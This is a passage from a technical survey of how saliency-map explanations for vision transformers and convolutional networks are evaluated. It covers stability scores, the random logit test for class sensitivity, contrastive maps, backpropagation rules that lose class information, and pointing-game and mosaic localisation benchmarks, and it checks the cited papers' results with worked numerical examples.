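COSE is the harmonic mean of consistency and sensitivity, so it is low if either is low. With a consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.1, COSE is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. A method that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect FASS score of 1, but its sensitivity would be zero, and so its COSE would be too.

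Daroya and colleagues trained their models with the same kinds of image changes they used for testing, so that these changes should not alter predictions or produce images unfamiliar to the model. Each model reached at least 75% accuracy on average over the five datasets. They tested seven saliency methods on ViT-B/16, Swin-T and two convolutional networks. Grad-CAM did best overall, as in FASS, even though COSE realigns the maps. This suggests that a lack of realignment exaggerates Grad-CAM's stability but is not the source of it. On datasets with very similar classes, such as bird species, Grad-CAM's maps varied little.

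Transformers had a higher average COSE than convolutional networks for every method, mostly because of higher sensitivity. For Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, convolutional networks scored slightly higher on consistency. The result therefore shows that maps on transformers change more when the prediction changes, but it doesn't show that they are more stable.

That is good only if a different output should come with a different map, as Daroya and colleagues expect. In one of their examples, a ResNet-50 mistakes a flamingo for an ibis after the image changes, and Grad-CAM highlights a different area. But the evidence for both birds might lie in the same place, such as the beak and neck, and then a faithful map could highlight the same area both times and score worse for it. A prediction can also flip between two nearly tied classes with almost no change in the computation. Sensitivity in this form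 also mixes a change of image or model with a change of target class, so it can't show which one changed the map.

### Stable for one method, unstable for another

Researchers sometimes use stability scores to claim that one model's explanations are more dependable than another's. In the ICML position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that such claims are invalid unless they name the saliency method or hold across several methods.

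Elangovan and Ting trained three convolutional networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. For the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), they trained only the new parts of each network, and for the next ten they also unfroze earlier layers. They then compared the saliency maps from epoch 8 and epoch 19 for the same image. They scaled each map to between 0 and 1, marked everything above 0.2, and divided the area marked in both maps by the area marked in either. All three networks ranked the classes with nearly equal accuracy, each with an AUC above 0.99.

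| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The most stable network is InceptionV3 with LayerCAM but DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++, though these closely related methods differ mainly in how they weight gradients. ResNet50V2 is the least stable with both, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the change when they call it a complete reversal. They sensibly used only the 2,430 of 3,354 images that all three networks classified correctly at both points in training, so every score is based on the same images.

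The experiment includes no transformer, and it does not measure attribution stability in the sense used here, because it changes the model and keeps the image the same. Further training may change what a network uses, and a saliency map should reflect that change.

The FASS supplement contains a similar reversal, this time with a ViT and with changes to the image. Whether the ViT's explanations are more stable than those of the convolutional networks depends on the saliency method. Under Gaussian noise on ImageNet, where all four models kept between 70% and 73% of their predictions, ViT-B/16 is the most stable model with Integrated Gradients (0.768, against 0.613 to 0.642 for the convolutional networks) and the least stable with Grad-CAM (0.822, against 0.877 to 0.915). The errors elsewhere in FASS call for caution, but these two comparisons need no realignment and avoid the perturbations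 with implausible retention rates.

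## Whether the map changes with the class being explained

COSE's sensitivity score mixes a change of image or model with a change of target class. To measure class sensitivity on its own, researchers keep the image and model fixed and change only the class being explained.

Suppose a saliency method gives the same map for "dog" and "cat". Both maps can be faithful only if the model uses the same parts of the image for both classes. If the "dog" logit depends on the dog and the "cat" logit depends on the cat, at least one map is wrong. We can't tell from the two maps alone which parts of the image the model uses for each class, so we need separate evidence of this before concluding that a map is wrong.

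### The random logit test

The usual procedure is the random logit test, which goes back to *When Explanations Lie* by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019). It has three steps:

1. Compute the map for class c, which is usually the predicted or the correct class.
2. Pick another class d at random and compute its map for the same image and the same network.
3. Compare the two maps with a similarity score, and average the result over many images.

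Sixt and colleagues used SSIM to measure how similar the maps for different classes were on 200 ImageNet photographs, with a lower score counting as better. On VGG-16, a convolutional network, one group of methods scored very close to 1, so their maps hardly depended on the class. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) lists the test under randomisation metrics, which it separates from faithfulness metrics. This classification is right because the score depends only on how much the map changes, not on whether it is correct for either class.

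The result also depends on which class is drawn as d. In *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, the network receives a temperature map and predicts the decade it comes from. For a map from the 1990s, the random class might be the 1900s, or it might be the 2000s, which a network could reasonably recognise from much the same regions as the 1990s. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds among its thousand classes. For a photograph of a beagle, the random class is occasionally another hound but usually something unrelated, such as a toaster, so the average score mostly compares the saliency map for a dog with maps for objects that aren't in the photograph.

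Averaging can also hide large similarities, because positive and negative values cancel. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) proposes replacing gradients with "pullbacks", which treat the network's gates and attention weights as fixed during the backward pass. The paper averages the similarities first and then reports the absolute value of the result. On a ResNet-50, its SoftPullback method has an average of 0.062 with a standard deviation of 0.42, and its PullbackAscent method has 0.212 with a standard deviation of 0.19. SoftPullback looks more class-sensitive by this measure. But the root mean square similarity, which avoids the cancellation, is 0.42 for SoftPullback and 0.28 for PullbackAscent, which reverses the order. Whether a similarity of −0.5 should count as a large difference or as half a match depends on whether the sign of a saliency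 score means anything to the user.

### Bringing the class into an attention map

Raw attention and attention rollout always get the worst possible score on this test. Neither uses the linear head, the only part of a ViT that depends on the class, so their maps for c and d are identical and have a similarity of 1.

Transformer-MM, which Chefer and colleagues published in 2021, multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to that weight, keeps the positive part, averages over the heads and accumulates the result through the layers. For one layer with attention matrix A, this gives

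$$\bar{A}_c = \text{mean over heads of } \left(A \odot \frac{\partial F_c}{\partial A}\right)^+$$

Suppose the class token gives a weight of 0.4 to a patch on the dog and 0.4 to a patch on the cat. Raw attention scores them equally for any class. If the gradient of the "dog" logit is 2 for the dog patch and −1 for the cat patch, multiplying the weights by the gradients gives 0.8 and −0.4, and the method sets the negative value to 0. For the "cat" logit, the gradients might be reversed, and the cat patch would then score 0.8 and the dog patch 0.

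Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, use only the last transformer block. Their method, CDAM, takes the tokens $T_i$ that enter the last attention layer, after layer normalisation, and scores each by

$$S_{i,c} = \sum_j T_{ij}\,\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial T_{ij}}$$

where j runs over the entries of the token. This is a first-order estimate of how much token i contributes to the logit, and it would be exact if the logit were linear in the token. A patch token can reach the class token in this layer only through its attention weight, so a patch with no attention gets a score of zero. CDAM therefore keeps the outline of the attention map but adds a sign: positive for evidence in favour of the class and negative for evidence against it. Smooth CDAM and Integrated CDAM apply the ideas of SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients to these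 tokens instead of to pixels.

Brocki and colleagues acknowledge that CDAM explains only the head and the final block. CDAM scores tokens late in the network, so reading those scores as a map of the image also assumes that each token still represents its own patch.

An early benchmark for class sensitivity on ViTs used 1,000 ImageNet validation images with more than one labelled object. Some images had two labels for the same thing, such as "notebook" and "laptop". These pairs were removed by limiting the similarity between a language model's embeddings of the class names. The classifier was a small ViT with 8-pixel patches, trained without labels using DINO, plus a linear head that reached 77.0% accuracy on ImageNet.

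For each image, they chose one of the two classes and recorded its logit while blurring pixels in order of saliency. The fidelity score is the area between two curves, one from blurring the least important pixels first and the other from blurring the most important first. They computed this score with the measured class's map and then with the other class's map, and subtracted the second result from the first to get the class-sensitivity score. The middle column below is the fidelity score for the other class's map, calculated by subtracting the class-sensitivity score from the fidelity score for the measured class's map.

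| Method | Fidelity with the measured class's map | Fidelity with the other class's map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth CDAM | 827 | 4 | 823 |
| CDAM | 632 | −107 | 739 |
| Grad-CAM | 643 | −38 | 681 |
| Integrated Gradients | 574 | 34 | 540 |
| Transformer-MM | 643 | 350 | 293 |
| Partial LRP | 348 | 345 | 3 |
| Attention map | 393 | 393 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | −4 | 7 | −11 |

Transformer-MM is as faithful as Grad-CAM when it explains the right class, but its map for the wrong class keeps more than half of that fidelity. This may be partly because it drops the negative products. CDAM's map for the wrong class is less useful than having no map, because it ranks the measured object last.

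SmoothGrad and the attention map both score about zero, for different reasons. The attention map is moderately useful but is the same for every class. SmoothGrad's maps may change a great deal with the class, but they have no fidelity for either class, so fidelity doesn't drop when the class is wrong. The benchmark thus measures useful class sensitivity, and a method can fail it even if its maps change with the class. The random logit test would separate these two cases, but it would also give a good score to a method that changes its map at random.

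### Images with two objects

Class-insensitive methods went unnoticed for years partly because of the test images. Sixt and colleagues point out that the standard datasets mostly show one kind of object per image. On such images, a method that marks whatever stands out will usually mark the right object.

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, provide the clearest evidence that this matters on a ViT-B/16. Their method, BiCAM, scores patch i for class c by

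$$M_i = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} a_i^{\ell h}\,\big(v_i^{\ell h}\cdot g_c^{\ell h}\big)$$

Here $a_i^{\ell h}$ is the attention from the class token to patch i in head h of layer ℓ, $v_i^{\ell h}$ is the patch's value vector, and $g_c^{\ell h}$ is the gradient of the class logit with respect to what that head adds to the class token. The bracket is positive if the patch's value vector raises the logit and negative if it lowers it. BiCAM sums over the last eight of the twelve layers, softens the attention weights slightly and keeps the negative scores. On an image of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" has the opposite signs.

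Su and Luo scored the maps with a deletion test that removes the 196 patches one at a time. They used ImageNet and images with two classes from COCO and from VOC, a similar collection of everyday scenes:

| Method | ImageNet | VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| LRP-based CAM | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AG-CAM | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

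Rollout is the only method without a target class, and the only one whose score falls. Its gap to BiCAM grows from 0.11 on ImageNet to 0.31 on VOC. Most of the gap on VOC comes from removing the highest-ranked patches first. The model's score for the class then stays higher with rollout's ranking, averaging 0.71 compared with 0.47 for BiCAM's. This would happen if many of rollout's top patches lie on the other object.

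Object size could also explain rollout's poor results on VOC and COCO. Objects in these scenes are often smaller than those in ImageNet photographs, and rollout gives diffuse maps, so it might do badly on them even if only one class were present. The benchmark by Brocki and colleagues avoids this problem because it keeps the image and swaps the class. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that a map without a target class is inadequate when the image contains several objects.

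These results are weaker evidence for the ranking of the class-sensitive methods. BiCAM's lead over AG-CAM is only 0.01 on ImageNet and between 0.03 and 0.04 on the other datasets. Su and Luo also tried other settings for BiCAM on VOC. Their chosen settings gave the best overlap with the annotated objects, but using all twelve layers gave a slightly higher deletion score (0.475 against 0.463). Su and Luo describe both kinds of score as indirect proxies.

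### Two classes and one softmax

Some faithful maps fail the random logit test. The simplest case is a classifier with two classes, say benign and malignant, whose maps explain the probabilities after the softmax. The probabilities sum to one, so their gradients cancel:

$$p_1 + p_2 = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\partial p_1}{\partial x} = -\frac{\partial p_2}{\partial x}$$

When a model has only two classes, any pixel change that raises one class's probability lowers the other's by the same amount. The basic gradient method takes absolute values, so its maps for the two classes are identical, with a similarity of 1. If the researcher keeps the signs, the correlation between the same two gradients is −1, which looks like perfect class sensitivity. The gradients are exact in both cases, and the scores differ only because the sign was kept or dropped.

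Explaining the logits avoids this problem but introduces another. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount varies from image to image. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding the same arbitrary function g(x) to every logit can therefore change the logit gradients arbitrarily without affecting the loss.

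Suppose an image has two pixels, and the gradient of the "dog" logit is (1, 0) and that of the "cat" logit is (0, 1). The cosine similarity of the two gradients is 0. Adding the same function, with gradient (10, 10), to both logits changes their gradients to (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have a cosine similarity of 220/221, or about 0.995. The network's probabilities stay the same for every image, but its score goes from the best to nearly the worst.

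In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), a change to the model that preserved its outputs radically altered the Grad-CAM heatmap computed from the logit, which was supposed to locate a soccer ball. The heatmap for the softmax output stayed the same. An attacker could make such a change on purpose, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) raises the possibility that two ordinary training runs could also produce models with the same outputs and different logit gradients. Comparing two models' random logit scores is therefore risky.

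### Two exact gradients that look alike

Even without a softmax or an added function, two classes can have nearly the same gradient. Since every logit of a ViT is $F_c = w_c\cdot y + b_c$, with the same summary vector y, the gradient map before taking absolute values is

$$\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial x} = J^\top w_c$$

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each entry of y with respect to each pixel. Only $w_c$ depends on the class.

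Suppose the image has two pixels and y = (10x₁, x₂), so the singular values of J, the factors by which it stretches different directions, are 10 and 1. Let the class vector be (1, 1) for "dog" and (1, −1) for "cat". These vectors are orthogonal, which is as different as the head can make them without opposing them. The logits and gradients are

$$F_{\text{dog}} = 10x_1 + x_2,\quad \nabla F_{\text{dog}} = (10, 1), \qquad F_{\text{cat}} = 10x_1 - x_2,\quad \nabla F_{\text{cat}} = (10, -1)$$

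The cosine similarity is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98. With absolute values the maps are identical.

The method is working correctly here, because both logits depend mainly on the first pixel. If x₁ rises by 0.1, both logits rise by 1. If x₂ rises by 0.1, one logit rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1. A method that gave very different maps for the two logits would score well on the random logit test but misdescribe the model.

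The same argument applies to a real ViT-B/16, whose Jacobian has 768 rows and 150,528 columns. If small changes to the image move y much further in a few directions than in the others, most classes will have similar gradient maps. The example doesn't show how common this is in trained ViTs.

Satkiewicz and colleagues met a similar problem when they ran the random logit test on two convolutional networks and the transformer PVT. PullbackAscent often did worse than ordinary gradient ascent, although its pictures looked more specific to the target class. They suggest that high similarity between the maps for two classes may partly reflect visual structure that the classes share. This is plausible, since an image of a beagle contains fur and legs, which are also evidence for many other animals. But they base this explanation on looking at the pictures, and a direct check would have to change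 the shared parts and measure the effect on both logits.

### Class c rather than class d

In the two-pixel model, the first pixel dominates both logits but has no effect on the choice between dog and cat. The difference between the logits is

$$F_{\text{dog}} - F_{\text{cat}} = 2x_2$$

with gradient (0, 2). A map of this difference is a contrastive map. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes the distinction as one between "Why P?" and "Why P, rather than Q?". The ordinary map answers the first question and marks pixel 1, while the contrastive map answers the second and marks pixel 2. Both are faithful, but to different outputs of the same model.

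For methods that are linear in the logit, such as signed gradients and Integrated Gradients, subtracting the map for class d from the map for class c gives the map for the difference between their logits. This doesn't generally hold for methods that drop negative values, such as Grad-CAM, because its ReLU removes part of each map before the subtraction.

With more than two classes, the researcher has to decide what to subtract. Wang and Wang proposed a weighted version in 2022, which Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) reproduced in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?*:

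$$M_c^{\text{weighted}} = M_c - \sum_{s\neq c}\alpha_s M_s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{F_s}}{\sum_{k\neq c} e^{F_k}}$$

Each competing class counts in proportion to its probability. Two simpler versions subtract the average map of all other classes ("mean contrast") or only the map of the strongest competitor ("max contrast"). For gradients, the weighted version has a useful property:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c(1-p_c)\left(\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial x} - \sum_{s\neq c}\alpha_s\frac{\partial F_s}{\partial x}\right)$$

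The gradient of a softmax probability is therefore already a contrastive map, apart from its scale. If a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.70, "cat" 0.28 and everything else 0.02, the "dog" map subtracts the "cat" gradient with a weight of 0.93, and the "cat" map subtracts the "dog" gradient with a weight of 0.97. The two maps are almost exact opposites, much as in the two-class case. Eriksson and colleagues saw this in their reproduction, where the weighted heatmaps for the top two classes were nearly complementary and the ordinary heatmaps looked much alike.

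They also tested what each kind of map describes. On nine ImageNet networks, they repeatedly nudged the pixels in the direction of the map's sign, changing no pixel by more than 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Following the ordinary gradient or the mean contrast raised the target class's logit, while following the weighted or max contrast raised its probability and the model's accuracy.

A second experiment used a VGG-16 trained to recognise bird species, on images where the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the regions that Grad-CAM marked as positive and blurred the rest, with equal areas for both versions of the map. They then measured the probability of each of the top two species relative to the other:

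| Species | Original image | Ordinary Grad-CAM regions kept | Weighted Grad-CAM regions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Second most likely | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

Unlike the ordinary maps, the weighted maps highlighted regions that could change the model's choice between two species. Eriksson and colleagues also implemented the method for ViT-B/16, using Grad-CAM and a gradient-weighted form of rollout, and report that it works on that model.

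A drawback of contrastive maps is that they cancel evidence shared by both classes. If a model recognises both cows and horses mainly by the meadow, the map for "cow rather than horse" can leave the meadow blank. Someone looking for that shortcut would need the ordinary map. Contrastive maps also make the random logit test almost meaningless, because "c rather than d" and "d rather than c" are opposites by construction, whatever the underlying method.

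### Backpropagation rules that lose the class

The test is most informative when the method, rather than the model, makes the maps similar. Sixt and colleagues found such a case among methods that replace the gradient with a custom rule. One of these, the z⁺-rule, belongs to the LRP family and passes back only positive contributions. Each layer then corresponds to a matrix with no negative entries, and multiplying these matrices by a vector that selects the class gives the saliency map.

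Under mild conditions, a long product of this kind approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. A small matrix shows how fast this can happen:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\quad A^3 = \begin{pmatrix}14&13\\13&14\end{pmatrix}$$

If (1, 0) selects "dog" and (0, 1) selects "cat", the maps are the two columns of the matrix. Their cosine similarity is 0.80 after one layer, 0.976 after two and 0.997 after three. Scaling the maps for display removes the remaining difference in size. On VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were almost indistinguishable on an image containing both animals.

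To check that this was the cause, Sixt and colleagues fed pairs of random vectors into the backward pass instead of a class signal and measured how similar the results became. For nearly all the modified rules they tested on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99. DeepLIFT was an exception because its rule lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. This intervention makes their explanation convincing for the rules without negative values.

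In the two-pixel model, the similarity of 0.98 came from the logits themselves. Under the z⁺-rule, the maps agree even when the logits depend on different pixels. The random logit test gives a score near 1 in both situations, so a bad score needs a follow-up to distinguish them, such as the random-vector test or a direct change to the image.

Subtracting the map for the other classes doesn't fix this kind of rule. Contrastive LRP, an earlier method, does this subtraction, and Sixt and colleagues object that the convergence remains. If both maps contain almost no information about the class, their difference is small, but it looks class-specific when scaled to the full colour range.

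Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, note that the rank-1 argument covers LRP but not Guided Backpropagation, which behaves similarly, and they offer a broader account. In their theory, all these rules filter out negative terms, which pulls the map towards the input image. They prove that the map is approximately proportional to the input for a wide network with one hidden layer and random weights. They conclude that the maps show the input information the model uses for its decision. The theorem seems to count against that conclusion, because a random network's map shows the image even though the network has learned nothing.

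Neither account comes from experiments on ViTs, and neither applies directly to AttnLRP, which behaves more like a gradient with altered rules and can pass back negative values. Partial LRP showed the same problem in the CDAM benchmark, but Brocki and colleagues didn't investigate the cause. The mathematics does apply to attention rollout, which multiplies matrices of positive numbers whose rows sum to one. With enough layers, all rows of such a product become alike. The class token's row then resembles any patch token's row, so rollout gradually loses the information specific to the class token. This fits Su and Luo's complaint that rollout often makes tokens look uniformly important.

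### Likeness across images of one class

"Class consistency" can also refer to how similar the maps are for different images of the same class, with more similarity considered better. Two scores that measure this appeared in April 2026, but neither has been tested on Vision Transformers.

Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, introduced the Explanation Stability Score (ESS). For N pairs of inputs with the same label, it is the average cosine similarity of their maps:

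$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(M(x_1^{(i)}),\,M(x_2^{(i)})\big)$$

ESS was tested only on text, using film reviews from the SST-2 and IMDB datasets and three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT). The scores for each word came from SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many subsets of the other features. Despite its name, ESS mostly compares different texts, so it doesn't measure how stable attributions are under small changes to one input. Only the additional runs with paraphrased reviews come close to that.

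In *Quantifying Explanation Consistency*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compute the C-Score by comparing the maps for pairs of correctly classified images in the same class. The score measures the overlap of the two maps with a soft IoU, a version of intersection over union for continuous values, and gives more weight to bright regions and confident predictions. They tested six methods related to Grad-CAM on chest X-rays, with three convolutional networks over thirty epochs of training. In one network, the score for one method deteriorated a checkpoint before classification performance collapsed. They present this as an early warning signal, but a single case isn't enough to estimate how often such warnings would be false.

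Both scores compare maps entry by entry, so they depend on where the object appears in the image. Chest X-rays suit this comparison because the lungs are in roughly the same place in every image. In ordinary photographs, one bird may be at the top left and another at the bottom right. Two maps that mark these birds perfectly would have no overlap, while a method that always marks the centre of the image would get a perfect score.

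Aligning the objects wouldn't remove the ambiguity, because the evidence for a class can vary between images. A model might recognise one ambulance by its flashing lights and another, whose lights are out of view, by the lettering on its side. Faithful maps of these two images should differ. A low score can therefore mean that the model has several good ways to recognise the class, that its reasoning is erratic, or that the saliency method is noisy. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge the last possibility for ESS, which they describe as a proxy that inherits noise from SHAP.

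A high C-Score is also ambiguous. If every pneumonia X-ray in the training data came from one hospital that prints a marker in the corner, a model might learn to rely on that marker. It would then use the same evidence for every patient, and a faithful method would give it a high C-Score.

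## Whether the map falls on the object of that class

Researchers also measure class consistency by comparing the map with an outline of the object, which annotators draw as a rectangular box or as a mask that follows the object's edge. A map for "dog" should fall on the dog, and a map for "cat" on the cat. The random logit test shows only how much two maps differ, whereas a localisation score can also show which map is on the wrong animal.

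### Four localisation scores

The pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), uses only the highest-scoring pixel of the saliency map for a target class. The image counts as a hit if that pixel lies inside the outline of any object of that class, and as a miss otherwise. The final score is the hit rate for each class, averaged over the classes. The original experiments widened each outline by 15 pixels because one method's maps were only seven pixels on the shorter side before enlargement.

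The energy-based pointing game, from *Score-CAM* (2019), uses the whole map. It divides the saliency inside the box by the total:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{box}} M(p)}{\sum_{p} M(p)}$$

*The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022) uses the same ratio with a mask in place of the box. The mask covers all objects of the target class and extends four pixels beyond them, since the edges of an object may matter for recognising it. The final score is the average over all pairs of an image and a class that appears in it.

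Three of their maps for a ViT-B/32 show how the pointing game and the Weighting Game can disagree. The map for "zebra" is a hit in the pointing game because its peak is on the zebra, and 61.6% of its saliency is there too. The map for "person" is also a hit, but only 14.7% of its saliency is on the person. The map for "horse" is a miss because its peak lies just outside the mask, although 64.6% of its saliency is on the horse.

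Segmentation overlap compares the object's mask with the region where the map exceeds a threshold. The score is the Jaccard index, which is the area the two share divided by their combined area. A map that marks only a dog's head, say a fifth of the dog, scores at most 0.2, even if the model recognises dogs by their heads. The 2016 pointing-game experiments included a similar test with boxes. The contrastive version of the proposed method had an error rate of 57.0% on this test, against 38.7% for the ordinary version, although it did better in every pointing game. The contrastive maps usually marked only the most distinctive part of the object.

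The energy-based scores also depend on how the researcher treats offsets and signs. If the object is in the first patch of the four-patch map (3, 1, 0, 0), the energy score is 0.75. Adding 10 to every entry lowers the score to 13/44, or 0.30, although the ranking of the patches is unchanged. Signs matter when a second object counts against the target class. If a "dog" map gives the dog 0.8 and the cat −0.4, the score is 1 when the researcher drops negative values and 0.67 when the researcher takes absolute values, as Nishankar and colleagues do in their benchmark.

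Raatikainen and Rahtu also measured stability, so their results show whether the two criteria favour the same methods. They cropped and enlarged each image, applied the same crop to the original map, and computed the Spearman correlation between this map and the one for the cropped image. These are their results for ViT-B/32 on COCO:

| Method | Pointing game | Weighting Game | Weighting Game, small objects | Correlation after cropping |
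|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 34.2% | 30.6% | 13.8% | 0.505 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.2% | 27.7% | 9.6% | 0.634 |
| Grad-CAM | 32.4% | 26.7% | 8.8% | 0.669 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 16.3% | 16.5% | 3.8% | 0.132 |
| XGrad-CAM | 14.6% | 16.2% | 3.7% | 0.024 |

They conclude that a method must be sufficiently stable to produce accurate maps. The two least stable methods do localise worst, but the order is reversed among the other three, where the least stable method ranks first in the Weighting Game. Five methods on one model are too few to establish that stability is necessary, and "accurate" here means only that the map lies on the object.

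### What a map scores by chance

A localisation score means little without the score of a map that contains no information. Suppose an image has N pixels and the box contains B of them. If every pixel is equally likely to be the peak, the chance of a hit is

$$P(\text{hit}) = \frac{B}{N}$$

which is the box's share of the image. A box that covers 60% of the image therefore gives an expected score of 0.60 for a random peak. Over a whole dataset, the chance level is the average share. A flat map gets the same value in the energy-based game, since 60% of its saliency lies in 60% of the image.

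One way to correct a score s for the chance level p is to compute (s − p)/(1 − p). With p = 0.60, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75, and a score of 0.64 becomes 0.10. Segmentation overlap has a similar problem. A map with every pixel above the threshold marks the whole image, so its overlap with an object that covers 60% of the image is 0.60.

Nishankar and colleagues computed the chance level of the pointing game on 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object masks. The bounding boxes covered 59% of the image on average, and random points scored 0.61. The masks covered 18%, so the boxes contained more than twice as much background as object, and a point counted as a hit could easily be on the background.

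The margin around the object also raises the chance level. In a 224 by 224 image, a 100 by 100 pixel box covers 20% of the area. A margin of 15 pixels on each side raises that to 34%.

A random peak is also too weak a comparison, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Always pointing at the centre ignores both the image and the model, yet it scored 69.5% on VOC in the 2016 experiments, higher than LRP's 68.1% on one of the networks. The same experiments used a harder subset of images, in which the target objects covered less than a quarter of the image and another class was present. The centre scored 42.6% on this subset and the best method 72.3%, compared with 69.5% and 85.1% on all images.

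*Score-CAM* dropped images in which the object filled more than half the frame. Its energy scores ranged from 36.3% for RISE to 63.7% for Score-CAM itself, but we can't tell how far any of these scores is above chance without the average size of the remaining bounding boxes. Object size is still a problem in work on transformers. *HiLRP* (2026), which extends LRP to more ViT designs, attributes the pointing game's saturation on ImageNet-S to large, centred objects.

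### Mosaics of several classes

A mosaic test combines several images into one and measures how much of the map for class c falls on the tile that shows class c. In the Grid Pointing Game, which Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2021, the mosaic has n by n tiles, each from a different class. The score for tile $x_i$ is its share of the positive saliency $M^+$ in the map for its class:

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p\in x_i} M^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n^2}\sum_{p\in x_j} M^+(p)}$$

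A flat map scores 1/n², or 0.25 for four tiles. *DAVE* (2026), which proposes a saliency method for ViTs, uses this test together with the energy-based pointing game.

Mosaic tests are stronger than box tests because a method can't do well just by marking whatever stands out. Attention rollout, for example, gives the same map for all four classes. The four tiles' shares of that map sum to 1, so the average score over the four classes is 0.25 wherever the map falls. In a box test, the same method could score far above chance on images with one conspicuous object. The tiles also have known sizes, so the chance level doesn't vary with the photographs.

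The Focus score uses a different mosaic, with two of the four tiles from the target class and two from other classes (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021, *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*). Focus is the share of positive saliency on the two target tiles, so chance is 0.5. Grad-CAM scored 0.94 on average for a convolutional network trained to distinguish cats from dogs, and 0.49 when the network's weights were replaced with random ones.

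SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients often scored close to 0.5 even on trained networks. These scores partly depend on noise, so Arias-Duart and colleagues overstate the result when they call the methods nearly random. For example, suppose the pixels on the target tile alternate between +5 and −3, and the pixels elsewhere alternate between +5 and −5. Half of the positive saliency is on the target tile, so the score is 0.5. Averaging neighbouring pixels first gives +1 everywhere on the target tile and 0 elsewhere, which raises the score to 1.

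In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) blurred Integrated Gradients maps with a filter 257 pixels wide, on mosaics with tiles 224 pixels wide. On the convolutional network VGG11, the blurred maps scored higher than Grad-CAM in the Grid Pointing Game. Blurring didn't change the model or its gradients, so the low scores of the unblurred maps didn't show that the gradients lacked class information.

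Both mosaic scores ignore negative saliency. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, include it by treating positive saliency on target tiles as true positives and negative saliency on other tiles as true negatives. Suppose a map's positive saliency totals +6 on the target tiles and +2 on the others, and its negative saliency totals −1 on the target tiles and −3 on the others. Its precision, which equals Focus, is 6/8 = 0.75. Its specificity, the share of saliency on the other tiles that is negative, is 3/5 = 0.6. The extra scores apply only to methods whose maps have negative values.

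### When one tile affects another

Mosaic tests are based on the assumption that the evidence for a class lies on the tiles of that class. Arias-Duart and colleagues found a likely exception in a mosaic of peacocks and iguanas. Some of the Grad-CAM map for "peacock" fell on the round scale below an iguana's jaw, which resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. The Focus score was 0.49, compared with 0.82 for a mosaic in which the scale was hardly visible. If the network uses the scale as evidence for a peacock, its map is correct despite the lower score.

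Rao and colleagues have more direct evidence from a mosaic with two breeds of dog. The network had classified each photograph correctly on its own, but in the mosaic, covering parts of one dog changed the score for the other breed. Choosing only images that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence, as they did, therefore doesn't guarantee that each class's score depends on a single tile.

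Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that self-attention in a ViT can combine information from the entire image even in the lowest layers, so tiles can affect each other more easily. Some of the saliency a method assigns to the dog tile may therefore come from the cat.

The tiles also affect each other's share of attention, because the attention weights sum to one. Suppose the unnormalised weights from the class token are 4 for the dog tile, 4 for the cat tile and 2 for the other two tiles combined. The dog tile gets 4/10 of the attention. If a plain wall with a weight of 1 replaces the cat, the dog tile gets 4/7. The "dog" logit may then rise even though the dog tile hasn't changed, so a faithful map could give the cat tile a negative score.

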